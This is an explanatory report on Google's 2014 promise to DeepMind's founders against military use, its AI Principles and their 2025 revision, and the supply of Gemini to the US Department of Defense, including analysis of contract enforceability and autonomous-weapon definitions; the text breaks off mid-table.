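# DeepMind's promises against military use and the sale of Gemini to defense and intelligence customers

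## What did DeepMind promise, and what is Google now selling?

DeepMind is a British artificial intelligence company that Google bought in 2014. As part of the sale, Google promised DeepMind's founders not to use its technology for military purposes. Journalists have reported this promise (the 2014 condition), but nobody has published its text. In 2018, DeepMind and its founders also signed a public pledge (the 2018 pledge) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies. The signers promised not to support or be involved with lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack human targets without a person making the decision. DeepMind is now part of Google DeepMind, which builds the Gemini family of AI models. Google now supplies Gemini to the US Department of Defense, including for classified work.

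Google's Pentagon business is incompatible with the 2014 condition. Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, wrote that the old promise "is no more". Whether the business also breaks the 2018 pledge is harder to judge. A company can sell an AI model to an army without working on autonomous weapons, and whether the sale counts as support for such weapons depends partly on what the army does with the model and partly on definitions that are still in dispute.

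### Who builds Gemini and who sells it

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Hassabis has said his life's aim is artificial general intelligence, which he defines as a system with all the cognitive abilities humans have. That takes enormous computing power. Perrigo points out that only a few technology giants own enough of it, which gives Google more leverage over Hassabis than he might like to admit.

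TIME reported in 2024 that the lab kept a good deal of independence from Google's California headquarters for many years after the sale. Google meanwhile had its own AI research team, Google Brain. DeepMind's leaders tried to win more autonomy in 2021 and failed. In April 2023 Google merged the two teams into Google DeepMind, with Hassabis as chief executive. Hassabis and Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company, Alphabet, wrote in *Google DeepMind* (2023) that the merger was meant to speed up progress and to build more capable systems more safely. The merger also blurred what "DeepMind's technology" means, because the 2014 condition covered the work of one lab and Gemini comes from the combined unit.

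Google DeepMind builds the models, and Google Cloud, which rents computing and AI services to companies and governments, sells them. TIME reported that Google had bundled DeepMind's technology into its cloud software and sold it to militaries, including Israel's Ministry of Defense. One DeepMind employee told the magazine that whether to take on defense work "isn't really our decision any more".

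Hassabis no longer runs Google DeepMind day to day. On 5 August 2026, Pichai and Hassabis announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis would become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then the unit's chief technology officer, now leads it as senior vice president, reports to Pichai and oversees the development of Gemini. Jeff Dean, one of Google's most senior AI researchers, left after 27 years to start a new research company. According to *The end of an era at Google DeepMind* (Sen, 2026), employees saw the new structure as shifting power from London to California.

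Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) leads with delayed models, departing researchers and pressure from rival labs, so it would be a stretch to blame all this on the defense contracts. Still, Sen lists a "bruising internal fight over defense contracts" among the reasons insiders wondered whether Google had lost its way.

### What Gemini is

Gemini is a family of general-purpose AI models that can work with text, images, audio, video and computer code. The user writes an instruction, attaches any material and gets a result. A clerk can attach a budget spreadsheet and ask for a memo, and a targeting cell (the staff who choose and vet what to strike) could attach a month of surveillance reports and ask which buildings appear repeatedly. Both are asking Gemini to digest documents, and the two uses differ in what the documents contain and what people do with the answer.

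Gemini's ability to handle pictures and video further widens its range of uses. Hassabis told Perrigo that Google had extended Gemini beyond language partly because digital assistants and robots need to understand the physical world. An analyst could use the same ability to review hours of drone footage.

The Pentagon openly uses Gemini for clerical work. In December 2025 it launched GenAI.mil, an internal platform for generative AI, with Gemini as its model. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) describes staff using it to draft reports for legislators. The platform grew from 80,000 users at launch to 1.5 million by mid-June 2026, according to *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026). *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) puts the figure at almost 1.7 million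 by early July. Constantin describes the 1.5 million as daily users, while Hale writes only that 1.5 million workers use the platform. Hale's wording is safer, since the count could include people who tried the platform only once.

On 31 August 2026 the Pentagon announced that it had added ChatGPT, from OpenAI, and Grok, from Elon Musk's AI company, to the platform alongside Gemini, as Vincent reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026).

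Much less is public about the other end of the range. In April 2026, Google reached an agreement that lets the military use Gemini in classified work, according to a report by the Japanese news agency Kyodo, relayed in Sina's *谷歌与美国防部达成AI合作* (2026). Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) cited the war in Iran as evidence that AI already automates or advises on parts of the "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it. That claim is about AI in general and doesn't show that anyone used Gemini to pick targets.

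### What counts as a lethal autonomous weapon

Governments have no agreed international definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes. The usual way to sort weapons is by how much they leave to a person:

- **A person decides.** The operator picks the target and the weapon carries out the attack. Specialists call this having a human "in the loop".
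- **A person can veto.** The weapon picks its own targets and attacks them, while an operator watches and can stop it. The human is "on the loop".
- **No person is involved.** Once someone has switched the weapon on, it finds, chooses and attacks targets with nobody supervising.

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once switched on, it can "select and engage targets" (choose and attack them) with no further action by an operator. This is broader than "lethal autonomous weapon" as defined above, because the targets needn't be people. Israel's Harpy drone could find and destroy enemy radar transmitters on its own from the early 1990s, and Just Security considers it arguably autonomous by the Pentagon's technical definition.

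The department also counts weapons with a human veto as autonomous, calling them "operator-supervised autonomous weapon systems." That seems to fit the ordinary meaning of "autonomous" too, since an operator who doesn't object within two seconds has hardly chosen the target.

The department calls a weapon "semi-autonomous" if a person decides which targets it attacks, and such a weapon can still use a lot of AI. Software may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones, time the shot and steer the munition to the target. The operator may also choose a "specific target group" instead of a single target, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank in general. Just Security describes a case in which a brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter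 before the swarm arrives. If the drones then hunt down individual tanks across the area, it's unclear whether a person selected those targets in any meaningful sense.

A weapon can change category without any change to its engineering, because the category depends on whether its users let it act alone as much as on whether it can. The defense company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, meaning that they can run a whole mission under supervision. But according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, cited by Just Security, the operator in practice still makes the final decision on each attack. This is awkward for a company that supplies the AI, because the category may depend on a standing order that the company never sees.

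The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 restricts autonomous weapons but doesn't ban them. It requires that weapons allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American diplomats described this standard in 2016 as deliberately flexible. Autonomous weapons outside a few exempt categories need the approval of three senior officials before formal development, and approval again before the military fields them. The exemptions include supervised systems that defend bases and crewed vehicles by shooting down incoming fire. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Just Security infers that the US military doesn't currently authorize fully autonomous offensive weapons, but adds that the Pentagon has never directly said so.

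The directive also applies only to weapon systems. On a natural reading, it does not cover an AI model used in an office to summarize intelligence, even if an officer later uses the summary to choose a target.

These definitions may not last. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum giving the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and requiring a review every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The deadline passed on 3 September, but the January 2023 edition, cited here, still appears to be the latest the Pentagon has published.

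### All military use, weapons, or autonomous weapons only

A lot of the argument about Google and the Pentagon comes from people sliding between three different limits.

The 2014 condition banned all military use, including administrative work such as payroll as well as weapons. TIME's 2024 report described it as covering "military or surveillance purposes", and Perrigo's 2025 article described it as covering "military or weapons purposes". Either wording would have barred Google from supplying GenAI.mil with DeepMind's technology.

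Google's AI Principles, the company-wide rules it published in 2018, originally ruled out weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to cause injury. That is narrower than a ban on military use. As TIME noted, the principles didn't stop Google from selling AI to military customers.

The 2018 pledge sets the narrowest kind of limit, covering only autonomous weapons. A signer could help build an ordinary guided missile without breaking the pledge.

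Here is how four uses of an AI model fare under each limit:

| Use | Ban on all military use | Ban on weapons | Ban on autonomous weapons only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting a Pentagon report to Congress | Breach | No breach | No breach |
| Ranking possible targets for an officer who decides on each strike | Breach | Arguable | No breach |
| Steering a missile to a target that an operator chose | Breach | Breach | No breach |
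| Choosing and attacking people with no human decision | Breach | Breach | Breach |

The "arguable" entry matters most for a model like Gemini. Software that ranks targets in a headquarters doesn't fire anything, so a supplier can say it isn't a weapon. CSIS argues for treating the kill chain as a weapon system in its own right, and on that view the ranking software is part of one. The last column could also change if the officer approves whatever comes up on the screen without really looking at it.

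Each limit sits inside the next, so a company can give up a wide limit and still truthfully say that it keeps a narrow one. Something close to this happened at DeepMind in 2024, after nearly 200 employees signed a letter asking the lab's leaders to cut off military users' access to its technology. Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer at the time, replied at a staff meeting that DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weaponry or mass surveillance, according to notes that TIME reviewed. Her commitment was narrower than the ban on all military use that the staff had requested, and it covered only what DeepMind itself would design and deploy. For what customers did with the technology, she pointed to Google Cloud's terms of service.

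Even the narrow limits have become hard to keep in a Pentagon contract. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy on 9 January 2026 requiring vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, then refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using them in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. It wasn't asking for a ban on military use or on weapons in general. The Pentagon responded in February and March with coercive measures that Arms Control Today calls unprecedented.

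### Timeline

- **2014:** Google buys DeepMind and accepts the 2014 condition.
- **2018:** Google publishes its AI Principles. DeepMind and its founders sign the 2018 pledge.
- **April 2023:** Google merges DeepMind and Google Brain into Google DeepMind.
- **February 2025:** Google rewrites its AI Principles.
- **December 2025:** The Pentagon launches GenAI.mil with Gemini.
- **9 January 2026:** Hegseth orders that AI vendors accept any lawful use of their models.
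- **April 2026:** News outlets report the agreement that opens Gemini to classified military work.
- **5 June 2026:** Trump orders an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days.
- **5 August 2026:** Google announces that Kavukcuoglu will take over Google DeepMind from Hassabis, who becomes chair.
- **31 August 2026:** The Pentagon announces that ChatGPT and Grok are joining Gemini on GenAI.mil.

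## What did Google promise DeepMind in 2014, and could anyone enforce it?

Google almost certainly promised in writing, as a term of buying DeepMind, not to let militaries use the lab's technology. Accounts differ on what else the promise covered. It would have been hard to enforce, because the only parties with a plausible right to sue were DeepMind, which Google was about to own, and some shareholders, including the founders, who were about to sell their shares. The founders also wanted an ethics board to oversee the technology, but it met only once, and they failed to win anything stronger in the years of talks that followed. Nobody has published the contract, so every claim about its legal effect is inferred from how such contracts usually work.

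### What the promise covered

The New York Times' *How a Pentagon Contract Became an Identity Crisis for Google* (2018) gives the firmest account. It reports that the acquisition agreement itself permanently ruled out military and surveillance uses of DeepMind's technology. The article appeared that May, while DeepMind employees were protesting a Pentagon contract Google had taken on, so people at the lab had a motive to remind reporters of the promise. They had less reason to invent one, since Google could have contradicted them.

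*I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* (Turner, 2026) also quotes Hassabis as saying that "no technology coming out of DeepMind will be used for military or intelligence purposes". Alex Turner, a research scientist who left Google DeepMind in June 2026 over the deal, doesn't date the remark, but it is probably an early one. An article from about 2015 on comments by Suleyman, reposted on the website Madan, uses the same phrase, "military or intelligence". It mentions the ban right after the ethics board, which it calls a condition of the sale. The repost's origin is uncertain, so it is weak evidence on its own, but the match with Hassabis's wording makes it more believable and suggests that the founders discussed the ban openly within a year or two of the sale.

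The most recent evidence is from an April 2025 interview with TIME. Perrigo said Hassabis had signed a contract in 2014 under which Google wouldn't use DeepMind's technology for military purposes, and asked whether he had compromised. "No, I don't think so," Hassabis replied, then talked about the state of the world. He didn't dispute the contract or Perrigo's summary of it. TIME condensed and edited the interview, so it could in theory have cut a correction. But if Hassabis had thought the premise was false, saying so would have been the easiest answer.

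All these accounts use the word "military", but they differ on the second term. Hassabis says "intelligence", The New York Times and TIME in 2024 say "surveillance", and TIME in 2025 says "weapons". The difference matters in borderline cases. A ban on intelligence purposes would cover a CIA analyst who asks a model to summarize a week of foreign newspapers, but a ban on surveillance arguably wouldn't, because reading newspapers isn't watching anybody. A surveillance ban would cover a police force that searches street cameras for faces. "Weapons" adds the least to a military ban, mainly private arms makers. Hassabis's version probably deserves the most weight because he negotiated the deal, but he may have been paraphrasing, and a contract could easily list all of these.

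In Perrigo's question, the promise was that Google wouldn't *use* the technology for military purposes. A lawyer could argue that Google keeps such a promise when it sells a model to an army, because the army is then the user. But the versions from Hassabis and The New York Times rule out military use by anyone, which would oblige Google to control what its customers do.

Every version of the ban, though, covered only DeepMind's technology, so Google could take military work as long as it didn't use DeepMind's inventions. DeepMind's employees could protest against the 2018 Pentagon contract, but they had no obvious grounds for saying that signing it broke Google's promise to DeepMind.

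### Why Google agreed

Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating the sale, according to *DeepMind and Google*, an article in the magazine *1843* (Hodson, 2019). It's unclear how strong his bargaining position was. Hodson wrote that DeepMind had plenty of cash and didn't need to sell, but *Book review*, an essay on Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*, attributes the sale to uncomfortable funding constraints. The two accounts could both be true if DeepMind had money in the bank but very expensive plans.

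Facebook offered more than Google for DeepMind, and Elon Musk also tried to buy it. According to the review, Hassabis turned Facebook down because Mark Zuckerberg didn't seem to see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing, and he chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power. Suleyman was the founder who most wanted to press Google for an ethics and safety board.

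DeepMind could ask for unusual terms before it signed because it could still walk away. After that, the founders could hold Google to the deal only through a right that a court would enforce, an outside body with real power, or the threat of leaving. They tried to get an outside body and later threatened to leave.

### The ethics board on paper

Coverage in early 2014 focused on the ethics board. According to Afflictor's *An Ethics Board Will Have The Authority*, a blog post quoting the technology site Ars Technica, the board would have the power to decide how Google could use AI research. This was a remarkable concession for a company of Google's size, since DeepMind then had between 50 and 75 employees.

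Outsiders had little other information. In *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board*, Lin and Selinger (2014) asked what worried DeepMind so much that it had insisted on a board. They pointed out that Google had bought seven robotics companies in December 2013, including Boston Dynamics, which had US military contracts, but acknowledged that Google might have bought DeepMind only to improve its search results. Hassabis sounded relaxed in a 2014 interview quoted by 9to5Google. He said the company was "still playing Atari games" and presented the board he was setting up "inside Google" as preparation for something further off.

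Google wouldn't say who sat on the board. When someone asked Suleyman about it at a Bloomberg conference in June 2015, the company again declined to give names, Business Insider's *Google* reported. Nearly a year and a half after the sale, the public knew that the board existed and apparently had sweeping powers, but not who its members were or what its rules were.

Hodson reported some of the rules in 2019. According to a person familiar with the sale, Google and DeepMind had signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the acquisition, and senior barristers in London had drafted it. The agreement gave a panel called the Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core artificial general intelligence (AGI) technology, whenever it might be created, so Google could not take it over unilaterally. Another source told Hodson that all three founders sat on the board.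 DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about the agreement, saying only that ethics oversight had been a priority from its earliest days.

Hodson's source described the agreement as solid legal backing for DeepMind. If the source was right, it is much more serious than an advisory committee. But the account of its terms comes from one anonymous person, who seems to have thought well of it.

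Hodson also doesn't mention a ban on military use. The New York Times reported that the ban was in the acquisition agreement. The board's powers were in the Review Agreement. The two agreements may have been parts of one package, or the Review Agreement may have repeated the ban in a clause that Hodson's source didn't mention. As reported, though, the board had power over AGI, while the ban covered any technology from DeepMind, including technology far short of AGI.

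Google was already selling DeepMind's AI to militaries by April 2025, when Hassabis told Perrigo that AGI was perhaps five to ten years away. By his estimate, the Ethics Board had no AGI to control yet. The board could have functioned perfectly, with every power that Hodson described, and still had no standing to object to those sales.

### One meeting

The board met in August 2015 at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, attended. Musk was an awkward choice of host because he had lost DeepMind to Google the year before and, according to Mallaby, was still bitter.

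The invitation makes some sense given Hassabis's plan for managing the dangers of powerful AI, which *Book review* describes as getting the best developers onto a single team, something like a Manhattan Project. Under that plan, it was better to include possible rivals. Musk and Hoffman heard DeepMind's plans, and by the end of the year both were backing OpenAI, a new lab set up to compete with it. Mallaby says they used what they had heard to "double-cross" Hassabis.

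The board never met again, according to TIME, and Google's own AI Principles soon took its place. Musk and Hoffman's conduct explains why DeepMind wouldn't want them back, but not why nobody appointed other people. Probably neither side pressed for new members, since Google had little reason to revive a body meant to restrain it and the founders had by then started asking for something bigger.

In 2019, Hodson's article described the Ethics Board as still operating, with the three founders on it, four years after what TIME calls its only meeting. Perhaps the board still existed formally but didn't meet. Or perhaps the SpaceX gathering, which included outside guests, and the panel in the Review Agreement were different bodies that later accounts confused. Neither Hodson nor TIME reports that any such board made a decision about a military customer, so which explanation is right matters little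 for the 2014 condition.

Even a board that met would have been poorly designed as an independent check if the founders were its core. They could still have said no to the company, but they were its employees and had a lot of money at stake. Hodson estimated that Hassabis's stock from the sale was worth around £100 million, and a source told him that Alphabet had delayed by two years the date when the founders could leave with their full payout.

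### The talks on independence, 2015 to 2021

Starting in 2015, the founders tried to turn DeepMind into a semi-independent company. One version of the plan gave it a nine-member board, with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three from outside. If the DeepMind and Alphabet members had voted against each other, the outside members would have decided the outcome.

Such a board would have largely fixed the enforcement problem. DeepMind could have refused to license a model for a military contract, or gone to court over the 2014 condition, without Alphabet's permission. This assumes the board controlled the technology as well as the company, and Google had the most reason to resist giving up control of the technology.

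The founders' leverage was the threat to leave, with outside money to fund them. Hodson's reporting shows why that could work. Many researchers felt more loyalty to Hassabis and his programme than to Google, and Google would rather have them working in London than for Facebook or Apple. But leaving would have done almost nothing to protect the ban on military use. Google would presumably have kept the models, the code and the computers, and decided whom to sell them to after the people who cared about the ban had gone.

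Sundar Pichai refused. Google also had a reasonable commercial reason not to give outsiders the deciding vote, since it was covering DeepMind's large losses. In 2017, by Hodson's figures, DeepMind billed other Alphabet companies £54 million, spent £200 million on staff and lost £282 million. Personal relations may have made agreement harder. Larry Page, the Google co-founder who ran Alphabet, was sympathetic to DeepMind, but Pichai succeeded him in December 2019. *Book review* notes significant tension between Hassabis and Pichai from around 2017.

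In April 2021, DeepMind told its staff that the talks with Google were over, according to a Wall Street Journal report by Parmy Olson that TechYes summarizes. At some point the founders had suggested giving DeepMind the legal structure of a nonprofit, arguing that a single corporation shouldn't control AI this powerful. Google replied that this made no sense given how much money it had invested.

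According to Olson, concern about the concentration of power motivated the founders' plan, and the board seats were also about who would control AGI. Weapons seem to have been a side issue at most. The founders may have taken the ban for granted and used their leverage to seek what they didn't yet have. If so, that was a mistake, because the ban depended on the independence they failed to get. Hassabis has since come to believe that personal trust does more than formal structures.

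### Who could sue

If the acquisition agreement contained the ban in the words Hassabis used, and Google then sold a DeepMind model to the Pentagon, who could take Google to court?

DeepMind is the most obvious party to enforce the agreement. The New York Times called the contract an agreement "between the two companies", and Hodson wrote that both parties signed the Review Agreement. But DeepMind's directors would have to decide whether to sue, and the sole shareholder of an English company can replace its directors by a simple resolution. The directors also have a duty to promote the company's success for the benefit of its shareholders, which here means its owner. DeepMind could therefore sue only if directors whom Google could dismiss decided that the lawsuit would benefit Google. Any right DeepMind had under the contract lost nearly all its practical value once the sale closed.

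The founders are more likely to have been able to enforce the promise. A buyer of a company's shares normally contracts with the shareholders who sell them, and those included the founders. Perrigo also assumed in his question that Hassabis had personally signed. A founder who was a party in his own name would keep his rights no matter who owned DeepMind.

A founder who sued would still struggle to get much from a court. Damages compensate for a loss, and he loses no money when Google sells Gemini to the Pentagon. If he still held Alphabet shares, he might even gain. He would need an injunction, a court order requiring Google to stop. English courts grant these fairly readily to enforce an express promise not to do something, so the claim wouldn't be hopeless. But delaying the claim or going along with the conduct would count against him. Hassabis went on running the unit while Google sold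 its technology to militaries, and in April 2025 he defended doing so in print. A judge would want to know why he had changed his mind. Suleyman left Google in 2022, so he at least would not be suing his own employer.

Other sellers may have had the same formal rights. Hodson says Peter Thiel and other early investors made a return of about 5,000% on the sale. They seem unlikely to sue over what Google did with the technology a decade later.

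Employees, campaigners and people harmed by a military operation almost certainly have no claim. Under a 1999 English statute, the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act, an outsider can enforce a contract term if the contract says so, or if the term is meant to benefit an identified person or group. Commercial contracts routinely exclude this right, and "humanity" is not the kind of group courts have in mind. American law has a similar rule about intended beneficiaries. It is uncertain which country's law applies. London barristers drafted the Review Agreement, which suggests English law governs it, but a Californian buyer might well have wanted American law for the sale.

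### Whether the parties could drop it

The parties to a contract can normally change or cancel it whenever they all agree, without telling anyone else. If Google made the promise only to DeepMind, it needed only a formal agreement with its own subsidiary to cancel the ban. If the founders were also parties, Google needed their consent too, which it could have obtained through a line in a new pay package or in the terms of a reorganization. A founder can also lose the right to enforce a promise by acting for long enough as if he had given up that right.

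The New York Times used the word "never" to describe the ban's duration, which rules out an expiry date. Google and DeepMind could still end the ban if they both agreed to.

### What the 2023 merger changed

DeepMind's 2023 merger with Google Brain combined teams and management, but it doesn't seem to have legally merged DeepMind into Google. DeepMind Technologies Limited, the British company, still filed its own accounts for that year. A legal merger would have ended any contract between the two, because a company can't owe a contractual duty to itself. Without one, a contract between them could have legally survived the reorganization.

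The merger made it less clear which technology the ban covered. A ban on military use of "technology coming out of DeepMind" was easy to apply to AlphaGo, the Go-playing program that DeepMind built itself. It is harder to apply to Gemini, which people from both former labs built using the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017. Google could argue that Gemini comes out of Google as much as out of DeepMind, and that the ban never gave the lab's founders a veto over Google's main product.

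The argument isn't absurd, but it implies that the ban lapsed whenever someone else had contributed. Most modern software draws on work from several places, so such a ban would have been nearly worthless from the beginning, and a court might doubt that the founders had bargained for that. Gemini also comes from a unit called Google DeepMind, which Hassabis ran at the time. The outcome would depend on how the contract defined DeepMind's technology and whether the contract covered later work built on that technology.

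### The health unit as a comparison

DeepMind made hospitals another promise about its independence from Google. In February 2016 it set up DeepMind Health under Suleyman to build Streams, an app that warned doctors when a patient was getting worse. The app needed confidential medical records. Suleyman wrote that year that patient data would "at no stage" be linked with Google's accounts, products or services. He also set up an Independent Review Panel of prominent people from British health care and technology to oversee the work.

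In November 2018 DeepMind's founders announced that the unit would move into Google itself. Freedom of information requests showed that the partner hospitals got three days' notice. The panel had no power to stop the move. One member, Mike Bracken, had already quit in December 2017 because he thought the panel was closer to window-dressing than oversight. According to several people who knew of the episode, Suleyman scoffed when Bracken asked for the powers of a non-executive director. DeepMind said it did not recall this. The panel's head, Julian Huppert, thought the panel's freedom to speak publicly made it more radical than Bracken acknowledged.

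Like the ethics board, this oversight body seems to have had public standing but little power over DeepMind's owner. The hospitals, however, also had contracts with DeepMind. DeepMind told Hodson that none of these contracts had yet moved to Google and that they would move only with the partners' consent. According to MIT Technology Review, a spokesperson also said that the existing agreements and their restrictions on patient data were still in force, and that the hospitals would continue to decide how the data was used.

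Google could therefore take over the team and the app, and make Suleyman's public assurance look empty, but it still couldn't use the records however it liked. It had to deal with hospitals that it didn't own and that answered to patients and a data regulator. In 2017 the regulator had found that one of them, the Royal Free, broke the law in how it handled data for Streams. No outside organization had a similar role in the 2014 condition. If the founders had given a university or a charity the right to block military sales, Google would have needed that body's agreement to drop the ban, and the public might have heard about it.

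### What became of the ban

TIME reported the promise and then its disappearance in two articles, without naming anything that ended it. In a question to Hassabis, Perrigo mentioned only that DeepMind had since restructured. Turner calls the commitment a broken founding promise, which implies that it was still in force when it was broken.

Google may have obtained a formal release from DeepMind and the founders, perhaps during the talks on independence or the 2023 merger. It may have concluded that the clause doesn't cover Gemini. The clause may also still be in force, with nobody willing to invoke it.

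Hassabis's answer in April 2025 is weak evidence of a release, or at least of a shared understanding that the clause no longer applied. He said that "we've updated things recently" and then talked about Google's principles and the benefits of working with governments. Executives talk this way about company policy, which management can revise. It would be a strange way to talk about a contract he believed Google was breaching, and a risky one if a lawyer had told him it still applied. On that reading, Turner is right that Google went back on its word to the founders, but there may have been no breach that any of them could sue over.

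## How did Google's AI Principles replace DeepMind's limits, and what was removed in 2025?

Google seems never to have announced that company-wide rules had replaced the 2014 condition. In 2018, after staff revolted over a Pentagon contract, it published AI Principles in which it ruled out weapons but welcomed other military work. By 2022 DeepMind's own published rules had the same exclusions and no ban on military use. In February 2025 Google deleted the exclusions from its AI Principles but left in a promise to weigh benefits against risks. A 2022 DeepMind blog post still lists weapons among the things the lab won't pursue, but it's unclear whether anyone at Google treats that as a rule.

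### Project Maven

Project Maven, which began in 2017, was the Pentagon's first major effort to get AI from technology companies. The Intercept (2018) reported that the Pentagon wanted software to help analysts interpret imagery from its 1,100 drones, to better target bombing strikes against the Islamic State. Google won the contract in September 2017 through a Virginia contractor, ECS Federal, and kept it quiet until Gizmodo and The Intercept broke the story in March 2018. Google executives then played it down as a $9 million deal, although the company expected it to grow to $250 million a year.

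Several thousand employees signed an open letter against the contract, and about a dozen resigned. More than 700 academics signed another letter asking Google to cancel the contract, and asking Google and Alphabet to promise not to develop any military technology. That promise would have given the whole company a limit nearly as broad as the one DeepMind had obtained in 2014.

Google conceded much less. In *Google Backs Away From Controversial Military Drone Project*, Alba quoted Diane Greene, then head of Google Cloud, as telling her staff that there would be "no follow-on to Maven". Greene announced this on 1 June 2018, but Google kept working on the project until the contract ran out in March 2019. According to The Intercept's sources, Google also didn't promise to turn down other military AI contracts.

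Reporters learned less about where DeepMind's leaders stood. Silicon UK's *DeepMind Co-Founder Suleyman Departs For Investment Firm* counts Suleyman among those who resisted Google's AI work for the Pentagon, but it's unclear how hard he pushed, or whether Hassabis and Legg joined him. The 2014 condition didn't cover Maven, so anyone at the lab who objected to the contract needed a rule that applied to the rest of Google.

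### The 2018 AI Principles

Pichai published such a rule about a week after Greene's announcement. Google called the AI Principles "concrete standards" that would govern its research and affect its business decisions. They began with seven objectives, such as being socially beneficial and avoiding unfair bias. Google then named four kinds of AI application that it would not "design or deploy":

- **Harmful technologies**, meaning those that "cause or are likely to cause overall harm". Where there was a material risk of harm, Google would go ahead only if it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.
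- **Weapons**, along with anything else "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury".
- **Surveillance** that violates "internationally accepted norms".
- **Unlawful technologies**, meaning those whose purpose "contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

The weapons clause depended on what a technology was mainly for, so it clearly ruled out a missile guidance system. A general-purpose model that summarizes documents would be allowed, even if a customer used the summaries to choose bombing targets, because injuring people isn't the model's principal purpose. The word "implementation" might have extended the ban to a version of the model that Google had adapted for targeting, but Google didn't define the word and was the only judge of its own compliance.

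"Directly facilitate" was also open to interpretation. Software that spots a truck in drone footage contributes to an attack only if somebody later decides to strike the truck. On that reading, Maven might have been acceptable. Yet according to The Verge's *Google pledges not to develop AI weapons*, a Google representative said the company would probably not have taken part in Maven if the AI Principles had come first. Google may have read the clause more strictly than its wording required, or it may have been trying to calm its staff. But it didn't put the stricter reading in the text, so later managers were free to drop it.

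Peter Asaro, an associate professor at The New School who had organized an academic letter against Maven, objected to the surveillance clause on the grounds that governments dispute the norms on espionage, mass surveillance and even drone surveillance. His comments appear in Stanford CIS's *Google Renounces AI Weapons; Will Still Work With Military*. If countries can't agree on the norms, a company can nearly always argue that it hasn't violated them.

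Below the list of exclusions, Google promised to keep working with governments and the military "in many other areas", such as cybersecurity, training, military recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. It also said it would actively look for more such work.

The AI Principles therefore applied more widely than the 2014 condition, since they covered everything Google made, but they restricted military use much less. They would have forbidden Google Brain from designing an image recognition system for a missile, which the 2014 condition did not cover. But they listed military recruitment as work Google was willing to do, whereas the 2014 condition would have prevented the Pentagon from using a DeepMind model to recruit soldiers.

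The AI Principles were also only a policy, which Google could rewrite without asking DeepMind, the founders or anyone else. Google had said from the start that it was willing to adapt its approach. By May 2024, its *AI Principles* ended the list of exclusions with a warning that it "may evolve".

### How DeepMind came to use Google's list

DeepMind had its own rules, called the Operating Principles. Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues (2022) wrote in *How our principles helped define AlphaFold's release* that these principles defined which research and applications the lab refused to pursue. The post is mostly about how the lab decided to release AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, but it includes a graphic listing ten principles. Six are commitments, such as scientific excellence and accountability to people. The other four are things DeepMind "will not pursue", and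 they match Google's four exclusions in the same order and in much the same words.

None of the ten is a ban on military use, and the post does not mention that DeepMind's founders had once obtained one.

Kavukcuoglu and colleagues wrote that these principles had been central to DeepMind's decisions since its founding and were consistent with Google's. The general spirit may well go back to 2010, but the exclusions almost certainly come from Google's 2018 document. DeepMind was therefore publicly describing its limits in Google's terms before the merger with Google Brain, and well before the 2025 rewrite. This suggests that the lab's leaders no longer treated a general military ban as part of its public identity. It doesn't prove that anyone had cancelled the 2014 condition, since a company can have a contract that it doesn't mention in a blog post.

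DeepMind applied its rules through an Institutional Review Committee, which met every two weeks to assess projects, papers and collaborations. Its rotating members included ethicists, engineers and security experts. For AlphaFold, DeepMind consulted more than 30 outside experts before the committee endorsed a release plan. This was a serious process for deciding how to release research, but it's harder to see how it would have controlled sales by Google Cloud, because the committee reviewed DeepMind's projects and another part of Google handled the customers.

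### The rewrite of 4 February 2025

Google's website still listed the old exclusions on Thursday 30 January 2025, according to an Internet Archive copy that Tiku and De Vynck checked for *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*. Google had removed them by the following Tuesday.

Hassabis and James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, announced new AI Principles that day in Google's *Responsible AI*, a blog post mainly about the company's annual report on responsible AI. The change comes near the end, after a summary of that report and an update to Google's safety rules for its most powerful models. The words "weapons" and "surveillance" don't appear in the post, so a reader could finish it without realizing Google had removed anything.

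Hassabis and Manyika gave several reasons for the update. AI had gone from a niche research topic to something nearly as common as mobile phones, and bodies such as the G7 and the International Organization for Standardization had published common frameworks since 2018. They also cited a global competition for AI leadership, and argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with shared values should build AI that, among other things, "supports national security".

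The new text has three headings: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. Here is how Google's *Our AI Principles* compares with the version it replaced:

| Subject | Before 4 February 2025 | After |
|---|---|---|
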